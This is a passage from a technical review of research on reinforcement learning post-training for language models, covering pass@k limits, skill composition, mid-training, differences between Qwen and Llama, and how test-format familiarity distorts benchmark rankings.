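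Even if these results hold generally, the limit only loosely predicts the final score. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and with each one the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A developer can also get past the limit by other means, such as SFT on a stronger model's reasoning. A model trained this way on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every k.

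### Eliciting a capability and creating one

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) offers terms for this dispute. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviour more reliable that the model could already produce within a realistic number of attempts. It creates a capability if it enables behaviour that the model could not previously produce within that many attempts. A higher benchmark score could result from either.

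Their argument starts from a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving away from the base model. The ideal result of such training is

q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where p₀(y) is the base model's probability of answer y, R(y) is the answer's reward, β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the base model is right once in 1,000 tries. With β = 0.2, the ideal trained model is right 13% of the time. With β = 0.1, it is right 96% of the time. If the base model's probability is exactly zero, it stays at zero for any β.

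An increase from 0.1% to 96% can therefore come entirely from elicitation, and halving the penalty can make that elicitation look like a sudden jump in ability. But the formula gives only the ideal result and assumes that training finds the rare successes. It is also of little use for runs with no penalty, such as those in which Yue and colleagues compared algorithms.

In Li and Liu's account, reinforcement learning and SFT can each help create capabilities as well as elicit them. Reinforcement learning can help create a capability when the developer combines it with search, software tools or rewards for intermediate steps, because these change which solutions the model can reach. SFT can do so when the training examples come from a stronger model.

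### Replies to the amplification view

One reply is that the training runs were too short. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would take a model past its base. Long runs are hard to interpret because they can fail for technical reasons. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that one run's score on programming problems dropped sharply as training continued, while in other cases scores levelled off. The team restored progress by resetting the optimizer and replacing the older copy of the model that a penalty discouraged the trained model from moving away from. A plateau may therefore reflect a run's settings rather than the model's limit, but that is not evidence that longer training finds new solutions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge in their experiments, although they think continued training on hard problems may produce them.

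A second reply is that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues first taught a model individual functions, withholding problems that required applying one function to the result of another. Reinforcement learning then taught the model to combine them. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result for a model that had learned only basic rules for rewriting symbols. After reinforcement learning, it solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

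Other experiments found that skills don't combine so easily. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, teaching each skill separately. The models often scored above 69% on each skill, but in almost all cases failed problems that needed both. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested chains of several problems, where each answer feeds into the next. When the SFT data included chains of two, reinforcement learning extended the ability to chains of three to five. Without any chains in the SFT data, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual problems.

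The choice of training problems may explain some of this disagreement. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on the skills alone was not always enough for the combined tasks. It recommends multi-step problems with checkable answers, but these help only if the model sometimes solves one.

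### Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first

A third reply is that SFT, which usually comes first, causes some of the narrowing that researchers attribute to reinforcement learning. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a model with one billion weights on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. They then started from each checkpoint and tried reinforcement learning alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

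After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning alone raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from about 2% to 18%, and it also raised pass@32 substantially. When SFT came first, pass@32 rose during SFT and then fell slightly during reinforcement learning, while pass@1 kept rising. The researchers call this second pattern "sharpening". They suggest that a model mostly refines solutions to the training questions if it has already seen them, and otherwise has to find its own.

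This doesn't mean that skipping SFT gives a better final model. From about 10 billion tokens of pretraining onward, reinforcement learning reached similar results on GSM8K with or without SFT first. On MATH, which is harder, the original model gained less from reinforcement learning alone and did not catch up with the versions that had SFT. The early results also varied a lot between runs. According to a companion blog post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), some runs from the earliest checkpoints brought no improvement, and the GSM8K results for those checkpoints come from the best of four random seeds. The rise from 2% to 18% may therefore not be typical.

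The blog post also describes a test of larger groups of attempts, which should find rare successes more often. Groups of 5 and 64 led to about the same final performance, even on questions the base model had answered correctly at most 8 times in 64. With small groups, a developer can use the same computing power to try more problems, which is another way to find successes.

Bansal and colleagues don't overturn the findings of Yue and colleagues, because the two studies tested different conditions. Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics experiments, and the base models still outperformed the trained models at large k. But the base models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to get ahead, and Bansal and colleagues measured only up to 32. The early checkpoints in the Bansal study were also much weaker, so their pass@32 had more room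 to rise. In that study, a higher pass@k before training generally went with a higher one afterwards, as both sides of the dispute would expect.

### Facts that a model rarely recalls

The evidence so far concerns reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied factual questions that models had to answer without reasoning first. They trained three models with seven or eight billion weights, rewarding each correct answer, and removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training questions. Accuracy still rose by an average of about 27% relative to the starting scores. Llama's accuracy on the Natural Questions benchmark rose from 30.2% to 46.4%.

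Before training, the researchers sampled 128 answers to every question. They then looked at test questions where the models' single most likely answer had been wrong before training. Training fixed about 52% of these errors when the correct answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the 128 samples, and still fixed between 6% and 13% when it had never appeared.

Yang and colleagues trained separate models on equally large sets of questions, each from a different level of difficulty. Questions with no correct answer in 128 samples made up about 18% of the full data, but training on these alone produced about 83% of the gain from training on all of it. Questions with 3 to 64 correct samples produced 70% of that gain, and those with 65 or more produced 31%.

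A model can learn so much from questions it failed in all 128 attempts because its chance of success may still be above zero. A model that answers a question correctly once in 1,000 tries on average will fail 128 times in a row 88% of the time. Yet one pass over 1,000 such questions, with 16 attempts at each, would yield about 16 correct answers. Rewards during training started close to zero and rose steadily, which fits this account.

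Successes can be too rare for reinforcement learning to help. On SimpleQA, where the models initially answered only 4% to 5% of questions correctly, it made no meaningful difference. The gain also depends on the automatic check. When the check accepted only exact wording, Llama's gain on Natural Questions fell from about 16 points to 2, because many correct answers received no reward.

Yang and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that training improved the models' access to facts they already stored. In support of this reading, the untrained models nearly caught up when they had 256 attempts. A base model's single answer can therefore badly understate what it knows, and even a sample of 128 answers can miss some of that knowledge.

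### Three starting points for reinforcement learning

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute has no general answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can do at the start. She proposes two measurements. The first is how often the model produces a complete solution within a realistic number of attempts. The second is whether it can carry out each necessary step when the evaluator supplies the intermediate result and names the next operation. A model's score on this second test is its success rate on its weakest step. Together they separate three situations:

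- **Amplification.** The model can carry out the steps and sometimes produces complete solutions. Reinforcement learning makes these more frequent, so pass@1 should rise much more than pass@k at a large k.
- **Missing combination.** The model can carry out every step but rarely or never puts them together. Reinforcement learning may teach the combination if a complete solution turns up during training. Otherwise the developer needs to provide examples, easier problems or rewards for partial progress.
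- **Missing skill.** The model lacks at least one of the steps and rarely or never solves the whole problem. It probably needs further mid-training or SFT first.

Qu tested the scheme with two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. The test problems required two to four operations, including both F and G. A solution earned a reward only if every intermediate string was correct.

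She trained three small models on F alone or on both operations, and also gave some versions 100 or 300 examples of combinations. She then gave every version the same 150 steps of reinforcement learning, repeated with three seeds. The table shows pass@1 before and after reinforcement learning, measured on 150 new problems.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
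|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.003 → 0.172 | 0.001 → 0.234 | 0.005 → 0.399 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.476 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 0.064 → 0.452 | 0.548 → 0.979 | 0.046 → 0.311 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 0.751 → 0.988 | 0.960 → 0.989 | 0.192 → 0.868 |

The fourth row shows that knowing the individual skills is not enough. All three models performed both operations almost perfectly, but none solved a test problem in 64 attempts. Two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning. Gemma did learn. Before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those few successes were apparently enough to get training started.

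A small number of worked combinations made a large difference. With 100 examples, Qwen3's pass@1 was only 0.064, but reinforcement learning raised it to 0.452 and raised pass@64 from 0.180 to 0.482. With 300 examples, pass@64 was already 0.893, and most of the gain was in pass@1. The same training method therefore widened the range of problems the model could solve when it started from 100 examples, but almost entirely amplified existing successes when it started from 300. Studies of combined skills may conflict partly because only some of their models ever happened to find a complete solution.

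The Qwen2.5 results also include a small rank reversal. The version with F and 300 combinations began with a lower pass@1 than the version with both operations and 100 combinations (0.005 against 0.046), but finished ahead by 0.399 to 0.311. Its pass@64 was slightly higher at the start, with 14 problems solved against 11. A difference that small is weak evidence, but it follows the pattern of models X and Y.

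The test of individual skills worked less well. The versions trained on F and 300 combinations almost always failed when asked to perform G alone, although they sometimes used it correctly within a longer solution. Qu acknowledges that her experiments don't establish that measuring separate skills improves predictions over measuring complete solutions alone. The models were also small, and the operations were artificial. A real mathematics problem can have several solutions that break down into different steps, and some of what a model needs, such as the habit of checking its work, is hard to isolate. There is also no principled way yet to set the boundaries between the three situations.

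### What pass@k cannot show

A high pass@k can come from lucky guesses, which reinforcement learning can't turn into a method that works on new problems. A model that guesses blindly on questions with four options is right a quarter of the time, as often as model Y is on the problems it can solve, and has a pass@16 of 0.99. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but a blind guesser with 1,024 attempts at a problem would still have about a 64% chance of getting it right at least once.

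Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. Of the 25 GSM8K problems that their base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one attempt with valid reasoning. The same was true of five of six problems on AIME 2024, after they excluded an ambiguous case. Guessing probably doesn't explain their main result, since they found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. But they checked few problems, and an evaluator who uses a large k on a new benchmark would need to repeat the check.

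A pass@k of zero is also ambiguous. Li and Liu point out that language models give almost every sequence of tokens some probability, so the useful question is whether a solution is likely enough to appear in the number of attempts available. If a model fails all 128 attempts at a problem, an evaluator can rule out only success rates above about 2.3%, with 95% confidence. Reinforcement learning can learn from far lower success rates because it makes many more attempts. A run with 100 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem makes 1.6 million attempts in 1,000 steps.

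The choice of problems adds to the uncertainty. Gemma failed all 9,600 attempts on Qu's test problems, which suggests its average success rate on them was below about 0.03%. That result did not indicate that the model could already solve a few of the training problems, or that its pass@1 would reach 0.476.

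## How pretraining data and reasoning habits make model families respond differently

In Qu's experiment, Gemma learned to combine two operations, while two Qwen models with the same preparation learned nothing. The better-known contrast is in mathematics, where reinforcement learning usually improves Qwen models a lot but often improves Llama models of similar size only a little. The makers of both families keep most details of their pretraining data private, so researchers have looked for the cause either by giving Llama extra training to see what makes it respond or by training small models from scratch on data they chose themselves.

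### The Countdown experiment

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared the two families on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, the player can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Solving it takes search more than mathematical knowledge.

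The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two base models with about three billion weights each, for 250 steps under identical conditions. They used PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO that estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of a group average. Each model made four attempts at every puzzle and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.1 for the right format.

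Qwen and Llama started with similarly low scores. Around training step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, while Llama finished at about 30%. The early scores didn't predict this gap, though they didn't rank the models in the wrong order.

Gandhi and colleagues then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to count four habits in the models' written reasoning:

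- **Verification:** checking an intermediate result, for instance by noting that a product is too high.
- **Backtracking:** giving up on an approach that isn't working and trying another.
- **Subgoal setting:** choosing an intermediate number to reach first.
- **Backward chaining:** starting from the target, for instance by asking which numbers divide it.

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama. Qwen's verification and backtracking increased during training as its accuracy rose, while Llama rarely showed any of the habits throughout. A model that detects a wrong total and tries again will solve some problems it would otherwise fail, which gives reinforcement learning more successful attempts to reinforce.

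### Adding the habits to Llama

These counts show only that the habits correlated with the improvement. To test whether the habits caused it, the researchers prepared several new versions of Llama and repeated the reinforcement learning. They made most versions using SFT on 1,000 Countdown examples written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They made two others by continuing pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text, selected to show the habits for one version and almost none of them for the other.

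| Llama's preparation | Result after reinforcement learning | Explanation the result counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with the habits | Level with Qwen or better | Llama cannot improve at this task |
| Examples with empty reasoning | About 30–35% | Any fine-tuning on Countdown is enough |
| Examples with filler as long as real reasoning | About 30–35% | Longer answers are enough |
| Examples with the habits but wrong answers | Same as with right answers | Llama needed correct solutions to copy |
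| Web text with the habits | Comparable to Qwen | Only Countdown examples can help |
| Web text with almost none of the habits | Limited improvement | More mathematical text is enough |

In the version trained on all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and reduced the other two. But every set of habit examples included backtracking, so the experiment doesn't establish that the other habits would help without it.

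A larger Qwen model rewrote both sets of web text as questions, thoughts and answers, and the researchers told it to include the habits only when it rewrote the first set. Some of the habits may therefore have come from the rewriting rather than the original pages. Exposure to Qwen's writing can't explain the difference by itself, though, because the same model also rewrote the control set.

The experiment is good evidence that missing habits held Llama back on Countdown. It is weaker evidence about other tasks, where different habits may matter, and about larger models. Llama-3.1-70B showed more of the habits than the small Llama, though it still did little backtracking. The researchers did not train the 70B model with reinforcement learning.

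### Preparing Llama through mid-training

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OctoThinker*, looked for mid-training data that would make Llama respond to reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics problems. They first trained the same two base models identically with GRPO. Qwen's correct answers grew steadily longer and its scores rose substantially. Llama tended to give a final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. It gained little, and its score on GSM8K fell.

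The team then gave Llama 20 billion tokens of mid-training on different collections of mathematical web pages, followed by reinforcement learning. Two collections, MegaMath-Web-Pro and an enlarged version of it, led to large gains. A third, FineMath-4plus, led to only marginal gains, and the model again repeated itself. Before reinforcement learning, the MegaMath models had been only slightly ahead, so the early scores poorly predicted how much the choice of data would matter.

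Worked solutions produced a similar mismatch. Making them a tenth of the mid-training data raised the early scores only slightly. After reinforcement learning, short solutions gave no improvement beyond that from the web pages, but long reasoning traces gave a large one. Adding 1% instruction-following data made the short solutions useful too.

Long traces also made reinforcement learning unstable, with sudden jumps in answer length and drops in accuracy. Wang and colleagues stabilised training for 400 steps by changing the prompt and raising the length limit in stages from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. A base model's poor response may therefore be partly due to a training recipe that doesn't suit it, which is a problem for comparisons that use one recipe for every family.

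In a longer run of 100 billion tokens, the checkpoints at 70 billion and 100 billion scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the later one was better afterwards. Similarly, the 801-30B checkpoints' scores after SFT kept rising when their base scores had stopped rising.

The team first trained its final models on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages, with a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). It then trained them on another 20 billion tokens with a falling learning rate, using three versions of the data, one with short solutions, one with long traces and one with both.

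At three billion weights, the version trained on long traces had the lowest average on four main tests before reinforcement learning, at 23.5, against 25.5 for short solutions and 27.3 for the combination. After reinforcement learning, it was slightly ahead of both and about level with Qwen2.5-3B. At one billion weights, the long-trace version also started lowest and remained slightly behind. The reversal was small and appeared at only one of the two sizes. The team also mid-trained a model with eight billion weights, but did not report reinforcement learning on it.

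### Which pretraining format survives

Neither study could examine the data Llama and Qwen were pretrained on. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion weights, on known mixtures of mathematical data. The mixtures included up to three collections of solved problems in recognisable formats. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are programs in two different styles, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language. These formats made it possible to tell which collection a model's answer resembled.

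A small model pretrained on all three collections at first answered in all three formats. Within one pass through the GSM8K training problems, reinforcement learning moved it almost entirely to the TinyGSM format, and accuracy rose fastest during the switch. Pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the base model, the model still gave some answers in ordinary language, pass@64 stayed stable, and final pass@1 was similar.

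Most runs settled on the format that was most accurate at the start, but not all did. One small model, pretrained on four passes of OpenMathInstruct1, began with 62% of its answers in that format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, then switched to TinyGSM, which was more accurate. Another, pretrained on eight passes, began with a similar mix, and TinyGSM was again more accurate, but this model settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and finished with a lower score. Because the two began with similar mixes, counting formats before reinforcement learning would not have predicted which one would switch.

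The outcome also depended on model size. Trained on the same three collections, the one-billion-parameter model settled on ordinary language, even though this had been its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM, and it finished ahead of the small model. A trial on a small model can therefore mislead researchers about which behaviour reinforcement learning will strengthen in a larger one.

Early scores can still predict how models rank after reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues tested five of the larger models on 500 problems from MATH before and after reinforcement learning on the easier GSM8K problems. The models started between 4.8% and 34.6% and finished in the same order, apart from two that had started level. In this test, including OpenMathInstruct2 in pretraining raised both the early score and the gain. The three models trained on it gained about 10 points each, and the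 other two gained 4 to 5.

### How much preparation is enough

The amount of relevant pretraining data can be very small. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million weights on generated word problems. Each problem was a chain of arithmetic operations in a setting such as a zoo or a school. In one experiment, the pretraining data covered problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, but only two-operation problems in another. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally.

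When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the model failed to transfer its skills to that setting. At 1% it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. The researchers accepted an answer only if every step was correct, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. An average over many ordinary benchmarks could easily miss such a small difference in the pretraining data.

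Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed computing budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning, counting each token of reinforcement learning as 5/3 tokens of mid-training. Pretraining had covered problems with up to ten operations. Using 20% of the budget for reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while 80% worked better on problems with 15 to 20. The best amount of mid-training for the same base model can therefore depend on the target task.

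Bansal and colleagues found that adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to the pretraining of their one-billion-weight model substantially increased its gain from reinforcement learning on MATH. Enlarging the model to four billion weights while using the original data raised its scores both before and after reinforcement learning but left the gain about the same.

The form of the fine-tuning data matters too, at least when rewards are scarce or unreliable. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) prepared Llama-3.2-3B in four ways. They used the model with or without 52 billion tokens of extra mathematical pretraining, and applied SFT on the same problems with either full reasoning traces or only final solutions. They then ran reinforcement learning under three difficult conditions: only eight training problems, wrong answer keys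 for 70% of problems, or rewards based on the model's own majority answer.

Extra pretraining combined with reasoning traces did best in all three conditions. Traces alone brought modest gains in two conditions and none in the third, which used wrong answer keys. Extra pretraining followed by final solutions helped a little with the wrong keys but failed in the other two conditions. Mathematical knowledge and a habit of reasoning therefore both contributed, and neither fully replaced the other.

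Llama's answers to mathematics problems were more varied than Qwen's, although before these interventions the researchers had expected Llama to fail because its answers were too similar to one another. Another language model judged that Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers less often than Qwen's did. With eight training problems, a version of Llama reached its maximum reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on a set of 500 MATH problems, while Qwen2.5-1.5B took 170 steps and gained 32.1. Llama had apparently memorised answers, and a high reward early in training was a bad sign.

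In these results, the match between pretraining and task matters more than the model family. Qwen kept its gains in mathematics and science when up to 70% of the answer keys were wrong. On graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data, its results deteriorated when 50% were wrong, as Llama's did in mathematics.

### Evidence from larger and newer models

*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison across families. It covers seven base models from four families, with 3 to 24 billion weights, that were mid-trained on about 27 billion tokens. Three of the models had two versions of mid-training, one with mathematics and code and another that also included science. The table shows these models before and after reinforcement learning on the same mathematics and code problems. The mathematics score averages three tests, and the science score comes from GPQA-Diamond,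 a very hard multiple-choice test.

| Model and mid-training data | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, without science | 38.0 → 42.6 | 19.5 → 23.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with science | 36.4 → 39.8 | 21.0 → 34.0 |
| Mistral-7B, without science | 29.3 → 48.6 | 16.0 → 29.1 |
| Mistral-7B, with science | 41.3 → 48.3 | 24.1 → 40.9 |
| Granite-3.3-8B, without science | 45.0 → 53.2 | 19.0 → 35.5 |
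| Granite-3.3-8B, with science | 48.8 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 52.9 |

In the first and third rows, which show the models without science data, Llama led Mistral by 8.7 points in mathematics before reinforcement learning and trailed it by 6.0 afterwards, although both had the same mid-training and reinforcement learning data. Across all six rows, the rank correlation between mathematics scores before and after reinforcement learning is 0.6.

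Mistral started 12 points higher with science data than without it, but finished at almost the same level. The lower starting score therefore probably didn't come from a lack of mathematical ability. It may have come from something reinforcement learning could easily correct, such as the form of the model's answers.

Adding science data raised Llama's science score by only 1.5 points before reinforcement learning but by 11 points afterwards, even though the reinforcement learning included no science problems. Both scores before reinforcement learning were below the 25% expected from blind guessing, which suggests the test was not yet measuring Llama's scientific knowledge. The final scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they are somewhat inflated, but that is unlikely to explain an 11-point gap.

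Runwal and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to four base models with seven or eight billion weights. Three stayed near zero on the AIME competition, and all four did much worse than their mid-trained counterparts. But they selected the mathematics problems using the mid-trained Granite model, keeping those it solved exactly once in 16 attempts. Such problems would be far too hard for most of the base models, which would rarely have earned a reward, so the comparison probably overstates how much mid-training is needed.

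Weight comparisons suggest that mid-training changes a model more than reinforcement learning does. In Granite, mid-training changed over 90% of the weights by at least 1%, whereas reinforcement learning changed about 4% by that much. Reinforcement learning changed a base model that had not been mid-trained by nearly the same amount, but the results were much worse, so the size of the change does not indicate whether the training worked.

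The largest experiments are Nvidia's, and they use SFT as the later stage. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Nvidia mid-trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has 30 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens of software data. After identical SFT, the model scored 64.5 on SWE-bench Verified with mid-training and 60.7 without it. On a multilingual version of the test, the scores were 62.8 and 55.8. For the 120-billion-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super, mid-training on 280 billion tokens raised the score on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, from 11.7 to 15.7.

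In a smaller trial on Lightning, most of the gain came from records of agents at work, which made up about a tenth of the mid-training data. Without them, the gain on SWE-bench Verified after full SFT was less than one point. The team kept the share of these records low because too much SFT-like data can reduce later gains from reinforcement learning.

The benefit of mid-training can also depend on the harness, the software through which a model operates its tools. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), mid-training changed little for Super in the harness Nvidia normally uses for testing, but in five other harnesses it raised SWE-bench Verified scores by an average of 8.6 points after the same short SFT. The gain was largest in the harness where the model without mid-training was weakest. Testing only in the usual harness would have missed most of the difference.

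These results extend the case for mid-training to models with 120 billion weights, but not the claims about reasoning habits or reinforcement learning. The largest model in the controlled studies that include both mid-training and reinforcement learning is Mistral-Small, with 24 billion weights. The direct tests of reasoning habits used models with three billion weights. The contrast between Qwen and Llama comes from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, which are now old. Many developers have since made mid-training a standard stage, so current families may differ less in how they respond to reinforcement learning, or differ for other reasons.

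## How unfamiliar test formats hide what a base model can do

Llama's early science scores in the PRISM comparison were below random guessing, so they were a poor measure of its scientific knowledge. Any benchmark score depends on both ability and task familiarity, which is a model's familiarity with the format and type of the test. Base models differ in both, so an early ranking partly reflects how much test-like material was in each model's training data.

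### How a model fails a test it could pass

Pretraining does not require a base model to stop after an answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that about 40% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's responses to MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, ended in repetition. The figure was about 20% for the 7B version and 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has had post-training.

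In other cases the model reaches the right answer but doesn't give it in the format the grading program requires. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) graded the same responses strictly, requiring the correct answer inside a marked wrapper, and leniently, also accepting a correct final number without one. Before reinforcement learning, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights scored 5.0% under strict grading and 27.5% under lenient grading. This model was already instruction-tuned, so even SFT doesn't guarantee that a model will use a particular format.

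A checkpoint's measured knowledge also depends on the form of the question. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested facts in several forms during one pretraining run. The model became competent at completing sentences by step 70,000, at multiple choice by step 99,000, and at negated multiple choice only by step 868,000.

Du and colleagues found that strict accuracy was within 2.5 percentage points of lenient accuracy multiplied by the share of responses with a valid wrapper. Differences in wrapper use can therefore reverse a ranking. Suppose hypothetical model P reaches the right answer 60% of the time and uses the wrapper in half its responses, while model Q reaches it 45% of the time and uses the wrapper in 90%. P's strict accuracy would be about 30% and Q's about 41%. If reinforcement learning teaches both models to use the wrapper every time and changes nothing else, P will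 lead by 60% to 45%.

### Giving every model the same preparation

One remedy, called train-before-test, is to give every model the same relevant training before comparing them. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) introduced the method and examined 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored higher than older ones, by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

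The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests, mostly because the older models improved. Some of the older models had been scoring at chance level before this fine-tuning.

Two further experiments suggest that familiarity causes the gap. Evaluators usually score the benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, without listing them as options. Scored this way, newer models led older ones by about one point at most. When the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice, the lead grew to 11 to 12 points, then nearly vanished once all the models had trained on multiple-choice data. They also recreated the gap by fine-tuning copies of the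 older models on task data. The copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, until further training of both groups removed the difference.

Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2 and Pythia at equal compute, and Pythia seemed unable to do either test. After the same fine-tuning, all three model families followed similar trends.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested whether equal preparation also makes benchmarks agree on model rankings. They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

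| Average agreement between benchmarks | Tested directly | After the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| NQ-Open (factual recall) with the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |

Ignoring ties, a rise from 0.52 to 0.76 means two benchmarks rank about 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. After fine-tuning, a single underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%.

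These results are good evidence that uneven preparation distorts early rankings, but weaker evidence about which model will be best after reinforcement learning, because the models were prepared with SFT and then retested on the same benchmarks. The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion weights, and the common factor rose with pretraining compute. Benchmark rankings should agree more for models that differ this much in size than for the similar candidates a developer usually compares.

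### Reinforcement learning as the preparation

Preparing models by SFT requires suitable training data, and the choice of data affects the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its MATH500 score varied by more than 16 points. Their own method uses reinforcement learning and normally needs only one labelled example:

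1. **Teach the format.** The model practises on a single problem with a known answer. In each step it writes 32 responses, and GRPO reinforces the correct ones. For MATH500, the researchers picked a problem at random from the easiest level and trained on it 100 times.
2. **Train on the test questions without their answers.** The model writes 32 responses to each question, and the most common final answer serves as the provisional key. Responses that match it earn the reward. This stage lasts 300 steps, with four questions in each.
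3. **Test the model.** It writes 32 new responses to each question, and the score is the average share that are correct.

The method also made model rankings more consistent. The rank correlation between GSM8K, which requires a written answer, and MathQA, which is multiple choice, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. The MATH500 score varied by less than a point across three choices of the labelled example. For a small model on GSM8K, the procedure took 6.6 times as long as testing directly, compared with 32 times for the SFT version. The method doesn't suit programming tasks, where agreement between responses is a poor guide to correctness.

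Wang and Heckel gave the same preparation to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to models that other groups had fine-tuned from it for reasoning. In the published scores, the fine-tuned models led their base by an average of 27.07 points. After the preparation, the average gap nearly vanished, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned ones. The published gap was larger for a Llama model with three billion weights, which scored 0.6 on MATH500, against 50.0 for its fine-tuned version. After preparation, the two scored 40.5 and 46.3.

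The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained by SFT on a much stronger model's reasoning. It kept a consistent lead, as a distilled model also did in tests by Yue and colleagues, so the method doesn't make all models equal.

Training a model on test questions, even without the answers, could cause overfitting. To check for this, Wang and Heckel trained models on 250 of the MATH500 questions and tested them on the other 250. Scores on the two halves were almost the same, so memorised answers to particular questions can't explain the gains. The test can't show whether the gains came from better reasoning or familiarity with the test format, because both would carry over to the second half.

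Part of the 27-point gap may come from poor testing of the base model. Wang and Heckel copied the published scores from the original papers, and Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers were often well below those in official or standardised tests. Wang and Heckel measured the scores after preparation themselves and capped responses at 3,072 tokens. The cap may have held back models that reason at length, in which case R1-Distill's real lead is larger.

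### A clinical test

Wang and Heckel also tried a benchmark with no training set, in which the model reads a patient's history, examination, laboratory results and imaging reports and picks one of four diagnoses. The first stage used four labelled cases, one for each diagnosis. Gemma-3-1B's accuracy rose from 21.9%, slightly below chance, to 42.3%. MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model that had already been instruction-tuned, rose from 69.4% to 86%. Two Qwen3 models became about as accurate as the doctors in an earlier study.

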